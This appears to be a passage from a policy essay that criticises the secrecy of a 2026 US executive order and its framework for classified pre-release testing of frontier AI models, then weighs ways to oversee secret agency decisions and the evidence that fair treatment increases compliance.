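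The White House framework for testing AI models combines classified tests with unpublished rules. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells the NSA's director to use classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may help officials choose those partners. The order says it authorises no mandatory licensing and creates no rights enforceable in court.

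The order classifies the tests, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the coverage threshold is also classified. The order does not classify the framework itself, but a White House official told Axios in August that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The administration then presented the framework to selected companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on those meetings, that the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and doesn't clearly define the term. Axios reported in September that even the companies involved were essentially relying on memory for its contents.

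By the autumn the administration was giving more formal reasons for secrecy. After suing, the nonprofit Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal authority, the names of the trusted partners and the terms of a related cybersecurity programme. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the refusal that The Information reported came in a letter of 30 October, in which the government withheld all 60 pages that officials had found.

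| Records | Pages | Reasons for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberations or legal advice |
| A draft executive order from May, which the government cited on legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

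The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names came from customer lists companies had supplied in confidence. The second reason is plausible, since a list of an AI company's most trusted customers would interest its competitors and foreign spies. The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. Officials may have classified it after August, or it may contain the classified threshold, but then they would have to explain why they could not release the rest of the seven pages. The government did not cite exemption 7(E), so it was not claiming that the framework would reveal a technique for investigating crimes. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

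Another possible explanation is that the framework was too unfinished to publish. A columnist at the news site Semafor compared AI testing with aviation in the 1920s and suggested that there was little to hide yet. But officials could have published the framework as a draft, and they were already influencing which models companies released. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and later that month OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these actions made the voluntary process compulsory in practice. It accepts that the government may have had good reason to act against Anthropic's models, but warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access, or hold back a company's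 model while approving a competitor's.

No evidence shows that either has happened, but the present secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to find out. According to Axios, companies sent back edits to a draft, and the public can't see which of them the White House accepted. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked the administration about the industry's influence. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, says that advanced models should undergo rigorous testing but that the public deserves to know how officials decide which ones to approve.

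Critics on the right make a similar argument. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says that an unpublished testing regime violates the rule of law. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the order cites no statute and that the administration would need one to make approval mandatory. Seeing the government's own account of its legal authority would help a company make that argument in court.

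The secrecy may also discourage companies from taking part. According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that firms outside the briefings would not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration left most open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. Allies are also uncertain about the framework. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

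Tech Policy Press proposes keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a measure of computing power or ability so developers know whether they face review. This would protect the tests and give small companies the same notice as large ones. The government could also publish who makes the decision, how long it can take and how a developer can appeal. The public has been getting less information about test results. Gizmodo, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing unit to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order.

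### What closed oversight can catch

**Legislative committees** can question officials and withhold money from a programme that doesn't work. Their oversight depends on members having enough time and agencies providing the right documents. Members who find a problem may also be unable to tell anyone. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had interpreted its surveillance powers. He could not describe the interpretation, and the NSA continued to collect phone records for another four years. The classified annex proposed in the Chip Security Act would put members in a similar position.

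**Inspectors general** work inside a department and can examine its files, interview its staff and test its defences. In 2015 a leak revealed that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The department replaced the acting head of the screening agency and ordered more training. Auditors of BIS could similarly send dummy servers through a customer's warehouse to see whether BIS inspectors noticed them.

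**Courts** are best at catching unlawful action against someone who knows about it and can afford a lawyer. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the government's actions against Anthropic, including the Pentagon's claim that it was a supply-chain risk, "illegal and baseless". Anthropic could sue because it knew what the government had done. But in 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it couldn't prove that the government was likely to monitor them. Judges can review classified evidence in private, as they do in criminal cases, but someone has to sue first, and a buyer that doesn't know it lost a licence because of secret evidence is unlikely to.

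**Cleared outside reviewers** have less reason than an agency's own staff to protect its reputation, and some have skills the agency lacks. The privacy board's report on phone records and the study of tax audits both found problems that the agencies had missed or not disclosed. Random reviews are much better at catching common errors than rare abuses. Suppose BIS makes 1,000 decisions from secret evidence and a reviewer examines 50 at random. If 100 decisions are wrong, the reviewer has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. If officials misused their power in only two cases, the chance of finding either is about 10%. To find favouritism, reviewers also need complaints, whistleblowers and the power to choose which files to open.

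Overseers outside an agency's control may still be under the president's. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general and removed three members of the privacy board, leaving it without a quorum. A judge later ruled that firing the inspectors was unlawful but did not reinstate them.

**Published totals and error rates** let the public look for trends without revealing individual cases. BIS could report how many inspections it made, how many companies it wrongly accused, and how often it reversed decisions that relied on secret evidence. Totals can mislead without context, though. The secret surveillance court rejected only 11 of about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, which suggested that it approved them with little scrutiny. Its presiding judge then reported that about 24% of applications in three months of 2013 had changed substantially during the court's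 review. An agency also discovers only some of its errors, so a low published error rate may mean that it rarely looks for them.

Publishing how much the agency misses can weaken deterrence. The airport tests implied a detection rate of about 4%, and an attacker who believed that figure might have risked an attack. An inspector general could tell Congress immediately, give the agency a deadline to fix the weakness, and publish the result when the deadline passed. Without a fixed deadline, an agency could wait until its results improved and might never publish bad ones.

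**Delayed declassification** can show historians what went wrong, but it comes too late for most victims. American agencies must normally declassify records of historical value after 25 years, with exceptions for sources and methods that are still sensitive. The government still censors parts of the 1972 memo on satellite verification. Chip-tracking methods become outdated in less than 25 years, so BIS could set an earlier date for releasing the details of devices it no longer uses.

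### Does fair treatment increase compliance?

Supporters of openness sometimes argue that people obey an authority more willingly when they think it treats them fairly. The psychologist Tom Tyler made the best-known case for this in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). His team interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities were legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and their views on legitimacy predicted their behaviour better than their estimate of the risk of being caught. But the survey covered everyday offences such as speeding and littering, and relied on self-reports. Law-abiding people may also be more inclined to trust the police to begin with.

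Results from experiments are less consistent. In an Australian trial, police used a script designed to show respect and explain their purpose at 30 of 60 roadside breath-testing operations. Drivers who heard it thought better of the police, though only about 13% returned the survey. When researchers tried a similar approach in Scotland, drivers were less satisfied with how the police had treated them. A later trial in three American cities trained officers in fair treatment and sent them to high-crime streets. Crime fell 14% relative to streets with untrained officers, but residents did not rate the police as significantly more legitimate, so the training may have worked for some reason other than increased legitimacy.

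Evidence about regulated businesses is more relevant to chip exporters. Braithwaite and Makkai found in *Trust and Compliance* (1994) that Australian nursing homes tended to improve after inspectors treated their managers as trustworthy. Inspectors may have trusted managers more in homes that were going to improve anyway, although the researchers tried to allow for this. Nursing home managers also met their inspectors face to face, whereas a distributor may deal with BIS only through forms and refusals.

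None of these studies tested whether publishing an agency's rules or error rates made people comply. DeAngelo and Charness also found that participants sped more often under the enforcement regime they had voted for, which is another reason for caution. Fairness probably matters most where officials depend on cooperation, as when a distributor reports a suspicious order or an AI developer volunteers a model for testing. It is unlikely to dissuade a smuggler who knows the trade is illegal and expects to make millions from it.
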